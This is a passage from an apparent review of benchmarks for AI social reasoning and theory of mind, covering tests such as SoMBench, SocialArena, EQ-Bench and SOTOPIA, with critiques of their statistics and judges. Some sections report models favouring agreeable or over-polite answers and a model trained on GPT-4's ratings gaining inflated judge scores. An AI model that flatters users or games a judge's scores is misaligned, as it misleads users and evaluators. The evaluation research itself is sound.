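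GPT-4o had written the wrong continuations to resemble the real one. When Yadav and colleagues replaced them with passages from unrelated conversations, GPT-5's scores rose to between 62% and 95%. They conclude that the original task removes the clues that the topic would give and leaves only reasoning about mental states. The task also removes the conversation's history, which a chatbot would normally have. Models did steadily better as the researchers restored it, so a low score on this task doesn't mean that a model would do as badly in a real conversation.

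The human results raise doubts about both tasks. A professional counsellor answered 20 of the continuation questions and got all of them right, while a co-author with expertise in analysing dialogue got 80%. These are good scores, but the sample is small. On inferring mental states, ordinary people scored only 24% to 32%, close to guessing, while leading models scored above 90%. Yadav and colleagues attribute the low human scores to the effort of reading long, specialised dialogues. Another possible reason for the gap is that GPT-4o wrote the answer options, including the correct ones, so other models may have found the correct ones easier to recognise than people did. GPT-3.5-turbo's part in writing SESI raised a similar concern. Professional checkers reviewed the options in DialToM and agreed closely on the mental states, so this is less likely to be the whole explanation.

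The label "functional" is also generous here, because the model chooses how other people's conversation continued and never takes part in it.

### Teammates who cannot see the same room

Models do have to act in *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which placed several copies of a model in a simulated house, each controlling one character. The characters had access to different rooms, knew different things, and could exchange only a few messages. For example, one might know which cabinet an object belonged in, while only another could reach it. At the end, the researchers also asked each character what another one knew. They kept only tasks that the models could complete when every character had all the information, so a failure should have more to do with sharing knowledge than with moving objects.

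On the hard tasks, seven frontier models averaged 45.0% on the questions about knowledge and completed an average of 5.2% of the tasks. Gemini-Pro, for example, answered 63.3% of the knowledge questions correctly and completed 6.7% of the tasks. None of the models completed the same hard task in all three attempts.

That is still a very large gap, but the way Juneja and colleagues built the hard set probably widened it. A coding agent wrote new tasks using older ones as examples, and for the hard set, 90% of those examples were tasks that current models had failed to complete. The researchers did not select for failure on the knowledge questions in the same way. In the standard set, where 80% of the examples were failed tasks, some models did better on the tasks than on the questions. Gemini-Flash completed 42.5% of the tasks and answered 27.5% of the knowledge questions correctly, and Gemini-Pro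 also scored higher on the tasks. The benchmark therefore shows that a model can be better at one skill than the other, but not that models in general can state more than they can use.

The individual failures are more informative than the size of the gap. Of 40 failures the researchers examined, 37 were coordination problems. In eight cases, a character did its own part but never told the teammate who needed to know. In seven, a character shared a vital fact only after its teammates had acted on a wrong guess. The characters may sometimes have known what their teammates were missing but given too little priority to telling them. These mistakes do not look like excessive friendliness, since telling a teammate which cabinet to use would have been both friendly and effective.

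### When the user's request rests on a mistake

A chatbot has more reason to please when the mistaken person is its own user. For *BASIS*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote 390 situations in which somebody asks for help based on a false belief. In one, a programmer sees an error message about a missing package and asks the assistant to reinstall it. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different Python environment, so reinstalling it won't help. A good assistant would work out why the user wants this and fix the actual problem.

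The researchers compared simply asking models for a solution with telling them to infer what the user believes and then use that inference. On average, the instruction to infer beliefs raised the quality of GPT-5.6-Sol's solutions from 24.4 to 37.5 points out of 100. Telling the model to think step by step raised it only to 26.0, so the benefit came from attention to the user's belief and not just from longer reasoning. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each gained about five points from the belief instruction. When Ruan and colleagues gave models the beliefs of a different user, the models' solutions got worse, which suggests that they used the content of the beliefs.

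These gains again suggest that models have an ability they don't use, but missing information was a bigger obstacle. With the same instruction and ten turns of earlier conversation, GPT-5.6-Sol's average rose to 68.4. Many of the requests were probably too short for a model to tell where the user had gone wrong.

The model that judged all these answers, Qwen3.8-27B, was also one of the models tested and showed the second-largest gain from the instruction. Its scores agreed well with those of human experts on a sample of 300 answers, so the general result is probably sound.

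A model might carry out a mistaken request to please the user or because it missed the mistake. One example in BASIS looks more like a missed mistake. A cook tries to dissolve sesame paste in boiling water as if it were a stock cube. InternLM, an open model, suggested adding egg yolk or cornstarch to make it blend, while GPT-5 explained that the paste didn't belong in the pot at that stage. InternLM's answer was obliging, but nothing in it suggests that the model had detected the problem and didn't mention it.

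The user is wrong in every BASIS situation, so an instruction to look for a false belief is always appropriate there. Elsewhere, the same instruction might make a model second-guess a programmer who really does need to reinstall a package.

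## NICE and SoMBench: tests designed to locate the errors

Two Chinese benchmarks from 2026 try to show why a model goes wrong as well as how often. NICE, from May, asks models to rank replies from best to worst, with each question testing one narrow skill. SoMBench, from July, asks several kinds of question about the same scene and links each wrong answer in advance to the kind of mistake that should lead a model to choose it.

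### How NICE works

Two researchers with a background in psychology wrote NICE's 137 questions in Chinese, adapting 88 of them from older material. The test has 11 dimensions, with 12 to 16 questions each, and these divide into 34 facets, such as nonverbal communication. Each question belongs to one facet, and Qi and colleagues kept the scenes short and controlled so that a wrong answer would point to that facet.

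For each question, the model ranks three replies. The best suits the situation, the middle one is partly reasonable, and the worst ignores something important or goes beyond what is acceptable. The model scores only if it gets the whole order right, which a random guess would do one time in six. Twelve evaluators who had not written the questions rated them for clarity, neutrality and fit with the intended skill, and the writers revised any question that scored below 3.5 out of 5.

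Asking a model to rank replies can reveal errors that asking only for the best one would hide. Suppose a colleague comes out of a meeting close to tears. Two models might both choose to ask her quietly whether she is all right, but one might rank leaving her alone second, while the other ranks hugging her in front of the team second. A model that tends to favor friendly replies could pick the best one and still rank an overdone kindness too high.

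Research on people gives this approach some support. In *Integrity situational judgement test for medical school selection* (De Leng, Stegers‐Jager and colleagues, 2018), prospective medical students rated good and bad responses to situations such as an offer to look at next week's exam paper. Scores on the bad responses correlated more strongly with two of four other measures of integrity than scores on the good ones did. The researchers suggest that people agree more about what is inappropriate than about what is appropriate.

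The middle of a ranking is less reliable. *Situational judgement tests* (Beesley, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) compared the rankings of 49 senior doctors with the official answers to ten practice questions for new doctors in the UK. The doctors' most common order matched the official one on only four questions. Most of the mismatches swapped two neighbouring options, but on one question their most common order reversed the best and the worst. Those questions had five options, which left more room for disagreement than NICE's three. Still, NICE gives no credit for a nearly correct order, and some of its "errors" may be swaps between options that are almost equally good.

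### Better overall, worse at communication

Qi and colleagues tested five leading models three times each in April 2026 and compared them with 14 Chinese adults who had at least an undergraduate education. The table shows the percentage of correct rankings on the whole test and on three of its 11 dimensions.

| Test-taker | Whole test | Using emotional information | Social responsibility | Communication |
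|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.8 | 100.0 | 97.2 | 38.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 36.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74.7 | 91.7 | 80.6 | 44.4 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 72.5 | 91.7 | 80.6 | 44.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.1 | 94.4 | 91.7 | 50.0 |
| Five models, average | 75.1 | 95.6 | 90.0 | 42.8 |
| 14 people, average | 70.4 | 82.7 | 72.6 | 51.8 |

The models' lead on social responsibility is unsurprising, because that dimension covers explaining one's reasoning and protecting confidential information, which developers care about. Communication was the weakest dimension for every model and for people. The evaluators had given its questions the lowest average rating for reliability, which covered clear wording and an accurate answer key, so flaws in the questions may explain some of the low scores. They don't obviously explain why models did worse than people on the same questions.

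The difference between models and people on communication is also small in absolute terms. The gap is 9.0 points, or roughly one question, since the dimension has 12 questions worth 8.3 points each. Qi and colleagues give the gap a 95% interval of 0.8 to 17.0 points, but they calculated it as if they had tested 15 models, when they had tested five models three times each. In 78.3% of the pairings of a model with a communication question, the model was right all three times or wrong all three times. Qi and colleagues reasonably conclude that the failures are systematic, but this consistency also means that the second and third runs added little information.

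*evalci* (2026), which presents a software package for comparing models, warns that treating repeated answers as independent makes results look more precise than they are. A formula from survey sampling, which *GYROval* quotes, shows by how much:

design effect = 1 + *ρ*(*n* − 1)

Here *n* is the number of runs per model and *ρ* is how closely the runs agree. If they agree perfectly, *ρ* is 1, the design effect is 3, and 15 runs count as only 15 / 3 = 5 observations. The interval for the communication gap then becomes about −0.3 to 18.4 points, so the gap could be due to chance. With the same correction, the interval for the models' overall lead of 4.7 points is about 0.5 to 9 points, which still excludes zero. Both intervals would be wider if they allowed for the choice of questions.

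Qi and colleagues also note that the two best models overall were the worst at communication, while Claude Opus 4.7 was the best at communication and the worst overall. They suggest that communication is a relatively independent skill that increasing model size and current alignment training may not reliably improve. The evidence for this is weak, because it comes from only five models and fewer than two questions separate the best from the worst.

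### The exaggerated bow

In one communication question about a first meeting, all the models and all the people agreed on the best way to behave. Another option was to bow at 180 degrees. 71% of the people ranked it worst, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked it second in all three runs. When the researchers asked for explanations, one person said that such a bow was implausible and broke real-world conventions, while GPT-5.5 described it as an expression of politeness.

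This resembles the friendly errors that Xu and colleagues found with SESI. GPT-5.5 apparently gave the bow credit for being polite and too little weight to whether it suited the occasion. Both models identified the best option, so a test that asked only for that would have missed the error. The error is also milder than the ones in SESI, because the models failed to see how bad the most deferential behaviour was but did not choose it.

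There are other explanations. A bow of 180 degrees would put a person's head near their feet, but a model that doesn't picture this may read it as a very deep bow. De Haan and colleagues suspected a similar problem when models lost track of a flower that was in plain sight. GPT-5.5 also explained its ranking after the fact, so politeness may not have decided it. A better test would vary the depth of the bow. A model that judges what fits the situation should prefer a modest bow over extreme ones, whereas a model that simply rewards politeness should rate deeper bows more highly.

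The published numbers suggest that this single question makes up the whole nonverbal facet, one of three in which Qi and colleagues locate the models' weakness. Qwen and Gemini got every nonverbal question right, and Claude and GPT-5.5 got every one wrong. If there was only one question and DeepSeek answered it correctly in one of its three runs, the models succeeded in 7 of 15 runs and the people in 10 of 14 cases:

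10/14 − 7/15 = 71.4% − 46.7% ≈ 24.8 percentage points

That is the gap Qi and colleagues report for the facet, though they call the result exploratory because the facet has so few questions. The bow example therefore shows that two models can overvalue politeness in one scene, but not how common the habit is, and two of the other models did not share it. Norms for bowing also differ between countries, and everyone who wrote or answered these questions did so in Chinese.

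Within communication, models trailed people most in conversations of several turns, by 52.4 points. Scores again varied widely, from Claude, which got every question right, to Qwen, which got none. Excessive politeness is a less natural explanation for these errors, since this facet tests consistency over a long conversation.

### SoMBench's planned mistakes

SoMBench covers 71 skills, from tracking beliefs to judging how stable an alliance is. For each skill, *ZenGen* (2026), the technical report that introduces the benchmark, specifies what the question should measure, what evidence the scene must contain, and which wrong answer is meant to catch a model that writes fluently but has poor social understanding. For implied meaning, the planned mistake is to take the words literally. If a host says "it's getting late", the wrong answer would be that the host is telling the guests the time.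 For broken social rules, the planned mistake is to criticise every breach in the same way or to treat bad manners as immorality.

A language model wrote the scenes and questions from these plans. Each scene has one single-answer question, one select-all-that-apply question, one true-or-false question, and one open-ended question. Using the same scene for all four questions is meant to show whether a model fails at one kind of reasoning or misunderstands the situation altogether.

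The designers then produced harder versions. Sometimes they kept the scene and replaced the questions, and sometimes they kept the questions and changed the scene so that, as far as possible, only one correct answer changed. The second method is close to the most direct check on understanding, because a model that follows the evidence should change that answer and keep the rest. *ZenGen* does not report how often models did this, and its scores combine the original and altered questions.

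The scenes also differ in viewpoint. When a character tells the story in the first person, the model must use only what that character knows. The 20 models averaged 57.8% on first-person questions and 59.8% on third-person ones. The gap was much larger for questions about perspective (8.7 points) and about identity and roles (9.7 points). Models may have used information that the narrator lacked, the mistake the designers wanted to detect, but the first-person questions may also have been harder in other ways. Neither viewpoint is always easier, since models did better in SESI when the story put them in the main character's place.

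### What a top score of 72% means

Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest overall score, 72.08%, followed by GPT-5.4 with 69.35% and GPT-5.5 with 69.09%. The small Qwen3-8B came last with 42.69%. About half of the 3,481 questions are harder versions, which the designers chose by testing candidates on several models and favouring those that models got wrong. The low scores are therefore partly a result of this selection, as with the hard tasks in EnactToM.

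Choosing questions that models get wrong also tends to keep questions with a faulty answer key. As a partial safeguard, two psychology students reviewed each question, answering it before they saw the key, and a third settled disagreements. The designers revised 447 questions after this review. The students' first answers could have provided a human score, but *ZenGen* reports none, so we can't tell whether 72% is below what an ordinary reader would score.

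The small differences between models are uncertain too. All 3,481 questions are based on 284 scenarios, and a model that misreads a scenario may miss several questions about it. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) shows that if scores on the questions about one scenario always rise and fall together, those questions count as one observation. At a score of 72%, the standard error would be 0.8 points with 3,481 independent questions and 2.7 points with 284. The actual standard error lies between these, so the 0.26-point gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 is too small to show that either model is better.

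The models averaged 94% when they had to choose one answer but only 56% when they had to choose all that applied. If these figures are right, the models rarely picked the planned wrong answers when they only had to find the best option, which is another reason to ask about the other options too. But part of the drop comes from strict marking. On a four-option question, a model that judged each option correctly 86% of the time would get all four right only about 0.86⁴ ≈ 55% of the time.

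The figures also need some caution because they don't fit the overall results. Weighted by the number of questions, the averages for the four formats imply a mean score of about 69%. The averages for the two viewpoints imply about 59%, which is much more consistent with a top score of 72%.

### Whether agreeableness earns marks

*ZenGen* criticises tests that give one overall score for how a social encounter turns out. It argues that a model can earn credit on them for being agreeable, cautious or generally kind without understanding the relationships or who knows what. Xu and colleagues also raised a worry about friendliness, but theirs was that it lowers scores rather than raises them. Both can happen, depending on how often the kind answer is the right one.

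The argument is plausible, but SoMBench's results don't test it. A test would need to count how often models chose agreeable wrong answers compared with other wrong answers, or compare results on questions where kindness is right with results on questions where it is wrong. *ZenGen* reports neither. Most of the planned mistakes it describes are failures of reasoning, such as confusing what is true with what somebody believes. Treating bad manners as immorality would even make a model too harsh.

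The weakest results suggest that friendliness is not the main problem. Models had their lowest average, 41.2%, on noticing that someone's beliefs contradict each other. The designers' definition of this skill includes asking for clarification instead of confronting the person, so a gentle manner should have helped. Models also did poorly at working out people's deeper motives (42.4%) and at spotting what a remark takes for granted (43.6%), as "When did you stop smoking?" assumes that the listener used to smoke. A model might let such an assumption pass to be agreeable, but it could just as easily have failed to notice it.

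The only direct description of overly kind errors is of a model the designers were training themselves. After a first stage of training, it sometimes chose generic comfort or a generic complaint instead of a response that suited the situation. It also tended to assume that success makes people happy, even in stories where it didn't. These errors suggest fixed patterns, some of them friendly, but the report doesn't give their frequency.

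That model is one of a family, also called ZenGen, that the report promotes alongside the test. The designers trained it from Alibaba's Qwen models on questions built from the same list of skills as SoMBench, so they had an interest in a test on which that kind of training would raise scores. The 27-billion-parameter version improved from 62.6% to 67.5% on SoMBench, just below GPT-5.5's 68.7% in that comparison, and had a higher average than GPT-5.5 across five social tests. It gained more on EmoBench, an outside test of emotional intelligence, where it rose by ten points, so the training did not simply fit the model to the designers' own test.

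The first stage of training, which concentrated on mental states, raised the smallest version's score on HiToM, a test of nested beliefs such as what Anna thinks Ben thinks, from 66.3% to 79.1%, but its SoMBench score fell from 49.2% to 47.3%. The larger versions improved on both tests. The 14-billion-parameter version gained 8.0 points on HiToM and only 0.6 on SoMBench, while the 32-billion one gained about four points on each. Better tracking of beliefs therefore did not reliably improve performance on the broader set of social questions.

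## SocialArena and EQ-Bench: replies judged by people and by models

Models picked the right option 94% of the time on SoMBench questions that asked for a single option. In a conversation, a model has no list to choose from. It has to think of something to say, decide how much of what it has noticed to mention, and find a suitable tone, and it can make mistakes that the test's designers didn't anticipate. Its score then depends on readers, who may reward warmth when the situation calls for something else.

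### Two former colleagues in a café

SocialArena, the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, has 5,702 scenes. In one, former coworkers Alex and Jamie meet for coffee. Three years ago Alex left to start a company, which has just raised a second round of funding. Jamie stayed, became a middle manager, and now faces a department restructuring. He mentions working three weekends in a row and answering emails at 2 a.m. The model plays Alex and speaks next.

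Alex could say that Jamie is strong and will get through it, which is kind but would suit almost anyone with a hard job. He could offer Jamie work, which might help or embarrass him. He could ask whether Jamie still wants to be there. In the scene, Alex's success has made Jamie re-examine his own situation, and Alex has noticed, so a good reply has to allow for how Alex's words will sound to Jamie.

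Before replying, the model writes out Alex's thoughts. It selects up to four of seven kinds of mental state, such as emotions, beliefs and hidden meanings, and works out what Alex should do. Then it writes one to three sentences of speech, with any actions in brackets. At least three annotators compare two models' versions without knowing which models wrote them. They judge the thoughts and the behaviour separately, can mark both as good or both as poor, and must give reasons.

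The annotators' instructions generally favour more empathetic or persuasive replies, except that a character shouldn't give way if that would look weak and cause trouble later, or sympathise with someone who has cheated or stolen. These exceptions give some protection against rewarding mere kindness. But the rules for choosing scenes excluded many of the situations where that protection would matter, including serious betrayals and conflicts in which one side's concerns clearly outweighed the other's. SocialArena therefore provides little evidence of whether a model can be firm with someone who is plainly in the wrong.

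### From votes to ratings

Wang and colleagues compared 15 models in all 105 possible pairs. Their 17,676 votes, at three or more per comparison, amount to at most 5,892 comparisons, or about 56 per pair. They turned the results into Elo ratings, a system designed for chess, in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other:

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

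If model A is 100 points ahead, this gives:

1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)) = 1 / 1.562 ≈ 0.64

Model A should win about 64% of comparisons and the weaker model about 36%, counting a tie as half a win for each. Elo ratings are also relative, so adding 500 points to every model's rating would not change any of the predictions. Because no people wrote replies for SocialArena, its ratings don't show how close the best model is to a socially skilled person.

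In 56 comparisons, a model with a true win rate of 64% could easily win anywhere from 51% to 77%. The ratings are steadier because each uses a model's results against all 14 others. Even so, the top three models, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-Max and Doubao-Seed-1.8, have similar ratings. Rankings also depend on the type of scene, and those for romantic scenes, for example, had little in common with those for conflicts.

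### What the annotators complained about

A language model sorted the annotators' comments into 100 points of praise or criticism about role-playing, reading mental states, or behaviour. Six of the ten most common points concerned behaviour, and criticism outweighed praise on nearly all the common ones. Models did especially badly at calming conflicts and bringing matters to a real conclusion. Wang and colleagues infer that models' social intelligence is limited by how they act, not by how well they understand.

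The top ten is weak evidence for that. Of the 100 points, 60 come under behaviour, 21 under mental states and 19 under role-playing. Ten points drawn at random would include six about behaviour on average, which is exactly what the researchers found. That so many of the points concern behaviour does show that annotators had a lot to say about it, but the number of complaints is not a failure rate:

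failure rate = replies criticised on a point / replies judged on that point

Behaviour can attract more complaints than the reading of mental states and still have a lower failure rate. Suppose annotators judge behaviour in 1,000 replies and criticise 300, and judge the reading of mental states in 400 and criticise 160. Behaviour receives almost twice as many complaints, but its failure rate is 30%, against 40% for mental states. SocialArena's design makes a result like this quite possible, because every reply contains behaviour, while a model's reply can leave out the mental states that are hard for it to interpret. Annotators are also told to count a correct analysis as better only if it leads to better behaviour.

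The headings also overlap. Whether a reply soothes someone and repairs a relationship is classed under reading mental states, although soothing is a behaviour, and sound logical reasoning is classed under behaviour.

The result on role-playing is more convincing because it compares proportions. Annotators' comments on staying in character were fairly balanced between praise and criticism, but their comments on mental states and behaviour were overwhelmingly negative. So a model can sound like Alex without working out what Jamie needs, and a test that rewards only a convincing character would overrate it. But the result also counts against the claim that models understand and merely fail to act, since annotators were unhappy with the understanding too. A better test would use the separate labels for thoughts and behaviour to compare how often annotators marked both versions as poor on each.

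### Analysis and reply on a Chinese social app

*SI-Bench* scores the analysis of a conversation separately from the reply. Its 2,221 conversations come from a Chinese social networking app, and each stops at a message that is hard to answer, such as a sarcastic remark, a rejection, or a question that tests the other person's commitment. Eight models and one human expert, a graduate student with a background in psychology, analysed and answered 312 of them. Three other graduate students gave each analysis and each reply 0, 5 or 10 points. The table shows average scores for the expert and four of the models, all from 2024 or 2025.

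| | Reading the other person's motive | Direct reply | Reply after written analysis | Comparisons won by the reply after analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.04 | 5.94 | 5.73 | 37.6% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 7.62 | 5.28 | 5.32 | 37.8% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 7.50 | 5.37 | 5.07 | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o | 5.63 | 4.54 | 5.07 | 48.6% |
| Human expert | 5.68 | 6.40 | 6.13 | 43.4% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the best direct replies of any model but scored 0.46 points below the expert on them, even though it beat the expert by more than two points at reading motives. Part of that lead may come from thoroughness. The models wrote longer and more detailed analyses, while the expert tended to give a first impression, and the scoring rules give full marks only for deep insight.

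The average score for replies is also ambiguous. A stiff, preachy or evasive reply gets 0, a safe but passive one gets 5, and one that takes the initiative gets 10. A model could average about 5 by being pleasant and passive every time, which would fit superficial friendliness, or by scoring 10 on half its replies and 0 on the rest. The top mark also requires charm and some control over the conversation, which suits flirting with a stranger better than comforting a friend.

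Writing the analysis first did not reliably help. In head-to-head comparisons, all eight models' replies after analysis lost more often than they won, and so did the expert's. The average scores were less consistent, with three of the models, including GPT-4o, scoring higher after analysis. In one conversation, the analysis recommended shifting the topic, and the model changed the subject abruptly. The reply it wrote without the analysis moved gently from the question of a phone call to simply keeping each other company. SocialArena makes every model write out its character's thoughts before speaking, so its format may have made some of the behaviour worse.

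### Warmth next to ability in EQ-Bench 3

Human annotation is expensive. Wang and colleagues spent $132,400 on it, and most tests of written replies use a model judge instead. The best-known example is the third version of EQ-Bench, from 2025. In the original, models only rated characters' feelings, and their scores correlated closely with their scores on an academic exam. In the new version, models play through quarrels, parenting problems and tensions at work over several turns, stating what they and the other person think and feel before each reply. In other tasks, they analyze a transcript.

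The default judge is Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It compares two models' transcripts on eight criteria, including empathy, depth of insight, and whether the model validated or challenged the other person as the scene required. These comparisons produce an Elo rating. The leaderboard also shows scores from 0 to 10 for traits such as warmth, assertiveness, compliance and moralising, but these scores do not count towards the rating.

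Because the traits are listed separately, a reader can check whether the highest-rated models are simply the warmest. Warmth can still raise the rating, though. Empathy is one of the eight criteria, and the same judge scores everything, so if it scores a warm tone as empathy or insight, the rating will rise too. According to its documentation, EQ-Bench shortens long outputs before comparing them, to limit any preference for length. A similar check for tone would be to rewrite the same reply in less warm language and see whether its score drops.

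### How well model judges match people

The evidence on model judges is sharply divided. Wang and colleagues had experts label 152 pairs of replies from SocialArena, then had individual human annotators and four models judge the same pairs. The annotators matched the experts' labels 84% of the time, while the models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, matched them 43% to 45% of the time. In the main data, 43.6% of votes went to the second reply. If the 152 pairs had a similar mix of labels, always choosing the second reply would have matched the experts about as often as the models did.

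The human figure probably flatters people, though. In the main data, all three annotators agreed on 39.2% of the comparisons, and exactly two agreed on 52.5%. Two annotators picked at random therefore agreed about 57% of the time:

39.2 + 52.5 / 3 ≈ 56.7%

Wang and colleagues compare their annotators with people guessing evenly among four labels. But the annotators chose one of the two replies in about 83% of votes, so two of them would agree about 36% of the time by chance alone. Kappa, a measure on which 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, comes out fairly low:

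kappa = (56.7 − 36) / (100 − 36) ≈ 0.32

The 152 pairs, which the experts had cross-checked, may have been unusually clear cases. The annotators also received training, worked examples and feedback, while the models got a single page of instructions.

*HEART* (2026), a study of emotional support, found much better agreement. Model judges chose the same reply as people in 78.7% of 1,125 comparisons, and people agreed with one another in 79.5%. In *ESC-Judge*, where two models each held a session with the same simulated help-seeker, a model judge matched PhD-level annotators on 83% to 86% of decisions.

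Some of the contrast with SocialArena comes from the number of labels, since a judge that only has to pick a winner would be right half the time by guessing. The subject may also matter, because someone asking for emotional support usually needs some warmth, so a judge that favors warmth would often agree with people there. It would agree less often about Alex and Jamie, or about two colleagues competing for a promotion. Having the same model judges pick winners in both kinds of scene, with no ties allowed, would show how much each difference contributes.

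### Whether judges reward warmth

*HEART* provides the most direct evidence. When its human raters were split, model judges agreed with people only 61.3% of the time, and when they differed, the models more often favoured warm replies that could have been addressed to anyone, such as saying you are really sorry the person feels this way and that it sounds tough. If five people split three to two, a judge that always sides with the majority still agrees with only 60% of them, so the 61.3% is not alarming in itself. But mistakes that lean towards generic sympathy are what one would expect from a judge that rewards warmth.

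People may have a similar preference. In the study, three people and 16 models wrote the next reply to each of 300 conversations in which someone seeks support. Raters who had no scoring guide and didn't know who or what wrote each reply preferred the model's reply in 46.8% of comparisons and the person's in 35.8%, with the rest tied. Counting ties as half, models scored 55.5%, a lead of about 38 Elo points.

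The human writers used a wider range of approaches, while the models relied heavily on reassurance, acknowledgement and encouragement. If the raters preferred the models for their steady warmth, that advantage should shrink when warmth stops working. The study included 20 conversations with someone angry, sceptical or unwilling to accept help. In these, people more often named the tension or set a limit, while models tended to repeat their reassurance. Leading models that had beaten the average person in ordinary conversations only matched the average person in these. This is consistent with raters preferring warmth, but 20 conversations are very few, and the study also reports that overall ratings were similar for the ordinary and difficult conversations.

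Raters may also have had good reasons for preferring the models, because people's replies can be blunt, hesitant or tired. When people and model judges chose the same winner, they often gave similar reasons, such as naming a feeling or proposing a concrete next step. The models' ratings correlated at 0.70 with an index of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, which suggests that they reflect more than a pleasant tone. With only 15 models, however, the plausible range for that correlation is wide, from roughly 0.3 to 0.9. The health-care company Hippocratic AI, one of the organisations behind the study, also had a model in the ranking, which came second, eight points behind GPT-5.

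Wang and colleagues checked their human annotators for other biases. The annotators chose the longer reply only 51% of the time, so length hardly mattered. The researchers did not measure bias towards tone because they considered it impossible in their design. That seems wrong, because tone varies constantly in social replies.

Using several judges solves only some of these problems. EQ-Bench 4, from 2026, has longer conversations and three model judges, which should reduce the influence of any one model's quirks. But in *HEART*, judges from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed with one another about 86% of the time, more often than they agreed with people or people agreed with one another. This may be partly because the models judge more consistently. But if it also reflects a shared bias toward warmth, averaging the three judges' scores would not remove that bias.

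### What the user wanted

Annotators in all these tests read conversations they had not taken part in. *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) asked the participants themselves. Eleven American adults held 200 conversations with undisclosed models on topics such as money, friends and politics. Afterwards they recorded, for each turn, what they had felt, what the model's reply had done, and what they would have liked it to do. They also compared three versions of every reply: the original, one the model rewrote after learning their preferences, and one they wrote themselves.

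Eleven newer models then read the conversations and predicted these judgements. Claude Opus 4.7 was the best at predicting which version the participant preferred, with 64.6% of pairs correct, compared with 50% for guessing. Five models' rankings of the versions disagreed with the participants' rankings more than they agreed, on average, although two of the five were very close to chance.

Some of these errors may come from a bias towards polished prose. Ten of the 11 models favoured their own drafts over the replies participants had edited. If participants usually liked their own version best, a model could score well by recognising human-written text, and one that favoured chatbot style would score below chance, regardless of how well either understood the participant.

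All 11 models were better at identifying what a reply had done (83% to 86% correct) than what the participant had wanted (77% to 83%). Pareto, which co-created the test, writes in *Introducing AttuneBench* that a model can follow a conversation accurately and still miss what the user wanted from it. The gap is unsurprising, because the text shows what a reply did, but the participant may never have said what they wanted. Participants' wishes are also an imperfect standard, since people often prefer advice that flatters them.

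The study also had Mistral Large grade the replies that the 11 models drafted. Its grades correlated at no more than 0.25 with any of the other measures, so a high grade from a model judge is weak evidence that the reply's writer could predict what the user wanted. AttuneBench's *Leaderboard* warns that the grades are one model's opinion and may be biased towards Mistral's own model, though that model's drafts ranked only eighth of the 11.

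Human outsiders may not predict participants' preferences much better than models do. Three people tried to predict the participants' judgements in seven of the conversations, and their accuracy at identifying the preferred reply ranged from 50.0%, which is chance, to 72.2%. The best model on each of those conversations averaged 66.5%. Seven conversations are too few for a proper comparison.

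## Influence and self-presentation: SOTOPIA, SocialEval and PerSo

A friendly manner should help least with influence and self-presentation. Warmth alone rarely persuades a seller to lower a price, for example, though a warm reply may be all that a grieving user needs. SESI tests these abilities by asking the model for advice. In other tests, the model has to persuade someone itself or judge which attempt at persuasion worked on a real person.

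### Bargaining over a phone

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *SOTOPIA*, had pairs of characters act out 90 scenarios. (They are not the team behind SocialEval.) A model or a person plays each character, knowing that character's goal but not the other's. On each turn the player can speak, gesture, do something, stay silent or leave, and the scene lasts at most 20 turns. A judge then scores each player on seven dimensions:

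- goal completion, believability and knowledge gained, from 0 to 10;
- the relationship with the other character and financial benefit, from −5 to 5;
- keeping secrets and following social rules, from −10 to 0, where 0 means no breach.

The overall score is the average of all seven.

In one scenario, Zane is selling a new Samsung phone for $650 and Giselle wants to buy it. Her private target is $454 and his is $610. Each earns a bonus for beating the target and a penalty for missing it badly. Zane offers $620. If Giselle accepts, she pleases him but pays $166 more than she had planned. Suppose a judge then gives her 2 for the relationship, 2 for her goal and −1 for finances. If she had held out and paid $450, the scores might have been 0, 9 and 1. With the other dimensions unchanged, agreeing costs her one point overall:

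((0 + 9 + 1) − (2 + 2 − 1)) / 7 = 1

GPT-4 did best of the four models tested in 2023, averaging 7.62 for goals. SOTOPIA then had people play the 20 tasks that were hardest for GPT-4. Human raters gave GPT-4 5.25 for goals and the people who played against it 6.53. Choosing tasks that were hard for GPT-4 probably widened this gap.

As the buyer, GPT-4 sometimes opened by offering its target price of $454, so any further bargaining pushed the price above its target. A person in the same role offered $400 and gave reasons, such as the lack of a warranty. When two characters wanted different music, GPT-4 tended to suggest that each choose a few songs, while people held out for their own choice.

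The compromise over music looks like friendliness, but the opening bid looks more like poor planning, since a lower offer would not have been rude. Human raters gave GPT-4 0.65 on relationships, slightly less than the 0.78 they gave the people it played against. It should have scored well there if it had been giving up its goals to get on with people.

These models are long out of date, but the scoring scheme is not. *Agentic Social Strategy Discovery* (2026) still uses the same seven dimensions.

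### What the model judge rewards

GPT-4 was also SOTOPIA's automatic judge. When models played the characters, GPT-4's scores correlated with human raters' scores at 0.71 for goals, 0.56 for relationships and only 0.22 for secrets. When the two differed, GPT-4's scores were more often too high than too low.

In *SOTOPIA-π*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) found that training a model on such a judge's ratings makes the judge's overrating worse. They trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, on conversations that GPT-4 had rated highly for goal completion. On the hard tasks, GPT-4 then scored the trained model 5.71 for goal completion and itself 5.89, while human raters scored them 4.29 and 5.25. GPT-4 therefore overrated the trained model by 1.42 points and itself by 0.64. The human raters agreed that training had improved the model, so it had learned some real skill as well as whatever raised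 GPT-4's scores. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) reports that several later training methods were tested only on SOTOPIA, so their results call for similar caution.

*SocialGym* (2026) compares a newer judge's scores with definite game results. Qwen3.8-27B scored the players in 4,588 games on SOTOPIA's dimensions. Even with goal completion left out, the player with the higher reward got the higher score in 81% of pairs, counting ties as half. But the transcript showed who had won, and the judge may have rated winners as more believable or better liked for that reason alone.

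### One model playing both sides

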